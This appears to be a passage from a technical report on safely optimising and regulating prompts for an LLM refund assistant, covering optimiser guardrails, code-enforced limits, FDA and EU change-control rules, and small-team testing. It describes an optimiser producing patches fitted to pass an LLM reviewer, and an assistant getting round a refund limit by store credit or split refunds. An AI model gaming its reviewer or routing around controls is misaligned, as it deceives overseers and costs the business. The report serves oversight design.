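| Mechanical checks | Almost nothing | 6: three instructions to use files or commands, two with too many examples, one placeholder in place of the scoring guide |
| Teacher | About 10,000 tokens | The log does not count these |
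| Rerunning the training cases | Tens of millions of tokens | 6 drops in the pass rate |
| Canary case | One written case | 1 |

The six drops matter most because each of those patches had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved it. One patch cut a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. If this was the nine-case suite, which started at 88.9%, five of its eight passes became failures, far more than the usual variation of one case. Neither code nor a judge found the problem by reading the patch, so a team that skips the rerun to save money removes the gate that stopped nearly half of the recorded events.

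The total of 13 probably overstates the number of serious failures prevented. It includes the placeholder, which a human caught. It also includes the two patches rejected for having too many examples. The Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples, while the mechanical check allowed one, so those rejections resulted from inconsistent limits in two files and the patches were not necessarily bad.

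Running the agent accounts for nearly all the token use. In the 100-case run, the test suite used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000. None of the guardrails intervened in that run.

Wahi acknowledges other weaknesses. The Teacher is a language model with the same faults as the judges it replaces, and it reads text written to pass its review. Each retry also gives the Optimizer more information about what this Teacher accepts, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be better fitted to the Teacher. The check for file and command instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list. Wahi has no mechanical remedy for some of the judge's faults, such as failing a correct explanation that uses different words.

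Wahi also makes no comparison with an ordinary optimiser, leaving that to a companion paper. So the case shows that these gates stop some bad patches, but not how many good ones they also stop.

### Moving rules out of the prompt

Some requirements don't have to depend on a prompt. Code can enforce a rule if the harness can recognise a violation exactly before it takes effect. That covers which tools the assistant may call, how much it may spend, and whether its output has the right form. It doesn't cover rules about meaning. Most of the refund assistant's rules fall partly on each side:

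| Requirement | What code can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | Reject a reply that does not parse, then retry | Putting the right content in the fields |
| Cite the paragraph | The cited paragraph exists | The paragraph supports the decision |
| "Not covered" | Give this answer when the search finds nothing | Noticing that the paragraphs found do not apply |
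| $100 limit | Refuse to pay more without approval | Not promising more in words |
| Other customers' data | The order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Not inventing details about others |
| Customer's language | Detect the wrong language, then retry | Writing the language well |

The rule forbids promising a refund above $100, so blocking the payment is not enough. A promise can bind a company by itself, as happened to Air Canada. The shop could have the model return the decision and the amount in separate fields, and have code write the sentence that announces the refund. If the model also writes an explanation, code can search it for amounts above $100, but the search would miss a promise such as "we'll refund you in full".

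The limit also has to cover every way the assistant can pay a customer. An assistant that can issue store credit, or nine refunds of $100 on one order, can get around a check on single refunds. This kind of gap is common in agents. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed the public code of 157 agents and found that in 152 the model could reach similar powers by more than one route. Of those 152, 93% had approval or authorisation controls, 70% had sandboxing (running actions in an isolated environment) and 66% had permission or policy controls, but the controls did not always cover equivalent routes. The percentages count any control present in the code, whether or not it works.

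Controls in code also need tests. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for the harness code that handles model output. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best general-purpose test generator detected 2. The tool also found 122 bugs in current versions of the ten agents. The project's developers had not known about 88 of them, and had confirmed 69 by the time of the paper. Because the tool missed most of the past bugs, generated tests can supplement hand-written ones but not replace them.

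After moving a limit into code, the shop should leave the rule in the prompt. Otherwise the assistant would keep offering refunds that the payment system refuses, and customers would get contradictory answers. The number of blocked payments is also an easy way to measure how well the prompt is working. If it jumps after a release, the assistant has stopped following the rule under the new version, and the shop finds out without paying a $900 refund.

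### Two legal models of controlled change

Regulators of other products have had to decide when a changed system counts as a new one. The two regimes below offer ways to approve a series of changes instead of one finished product, though neither covers the refund assistant.

In the United States, a maker of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a plan for future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain:

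1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the method for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has accepted the plan with the device, the maker can introduce the changes the plan describes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes can still require one. The FDA labelled its 2024 version of the same guidance "nonbinding recommendations".

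The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

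| | FDA change control plan | EU substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk AI systems |
| Main question | Does the accepted plan describe this change? | Was the change unforeseen, and does it affect compliance or purpose? |
| If planned | No new application | No new assessment |
| If unplanned | Possibly a new application | A new assessment if the change is substantial |
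| Express mention of prompts | None in the FDA's summary | None in the definition |

The EU's definition covers any change to a system, so it can include a new prompt even though it doesn't mention prompts. Schnurr's issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, suggests that official guidance should list "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may matter. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

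Prompts could become important here because some companies contribute little else. Schnurr describes a firm that builds a recruiting tool by sending a general-purpose model a job description, CVs and a prompt template. That firm is the provider of a high-risk system. If it later optimises the template and the tool starts to treat groups of applicants differently, the change could well affect compliance. Replacing the underlying model could also affect compliance, depending on what the original assessment anticipated.

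The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, the original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products under EU safety law as 2 August 2028. The EU has since put the postponement into law.

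Under both models, a developer benefits from describing future changes in advance, which is hard to do with an optimiser. "We will run GEPA every month" describes a method but not the resulting changes, because nobody knows what text GEPA will write. Capping the number of edits would not help much because, as Wahi argues, a small edit can change behaviour a great deal. A credible plan for prompts would have to define acceptable changes by their results, requiring every new version to pass specified tests by specified margins on cases the optimiser has not seen. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as a description of the change.

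Even a change that stays within its plan can cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor recalibrates a program that scores surgical risk, as its plan allows. A second vendor's warning system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, but nobody has validated it on the recalibrated scores. Similarly, the shop's accounting software reads the refund assistant's JSON. A retest should include the programs that use the output.

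### When nothing passes, or there is little to test with

A gate can be so strict that nothing passes, as one of Han and Kim's was on HotpotQA. When this happens, the team should first look for a cause outside the prompt, such as the output limit in that study, and then check whether chance alone could explain the failures. If neither explains them, the team may decide to allow a wider margin on a requirement, but it has to set that margin before testing on fresh cases.

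A team also can't always keep the old version. When a provider retires a snapshot, every remaining option is a changed system, and all of them may fail some gate. The team then has to decide which candidate does the least harm, and whether a human should handle the affected cases until a better version exists. If the earlier version's model still runs and the refund policy hasn't changed, a rollback shouldn't have to wait for a full test, because that version has already passed one.

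Small teams have a harder problem. By the formula for non-inferiority tests, 50 cases with a 10% flip rate support a margin of

$$m = 2.487\,\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{50}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 points. Such a test would catch a collapse like the one from 88.9% to 33.3%, but could easily miss a loss of five points.

Labelling the test cases is probably a bigger obstacle than token use. If a person needs three minutes to settle the right answer to each case, 687 cases take 34 hours, and someone who knows the policy well has to supply the cases that the policy doesn't cover. If each reply uses 8,000 tokens, running all 687 cases takes about 5.5 million, an eighth of what Wahi's 100 contract cases needed.

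A team that doesn't have this time can still do the parts that need few labels. It can pin the model snapshot, put the spending limit and data access in code, run the product's parser on every reply, and save each failure as a regression test. Editing the prompt by hand also suits such a team better than using an optimiser, because with so few cases the optimiser's best prompt may have scored well by luck. If a human agent corrects 20 replies a day and the shop keeps the corrections, it will have 687 labelled cases in five weeks. Cases about expensive orders will accumulate much more slowly, so those are the ones to write first.
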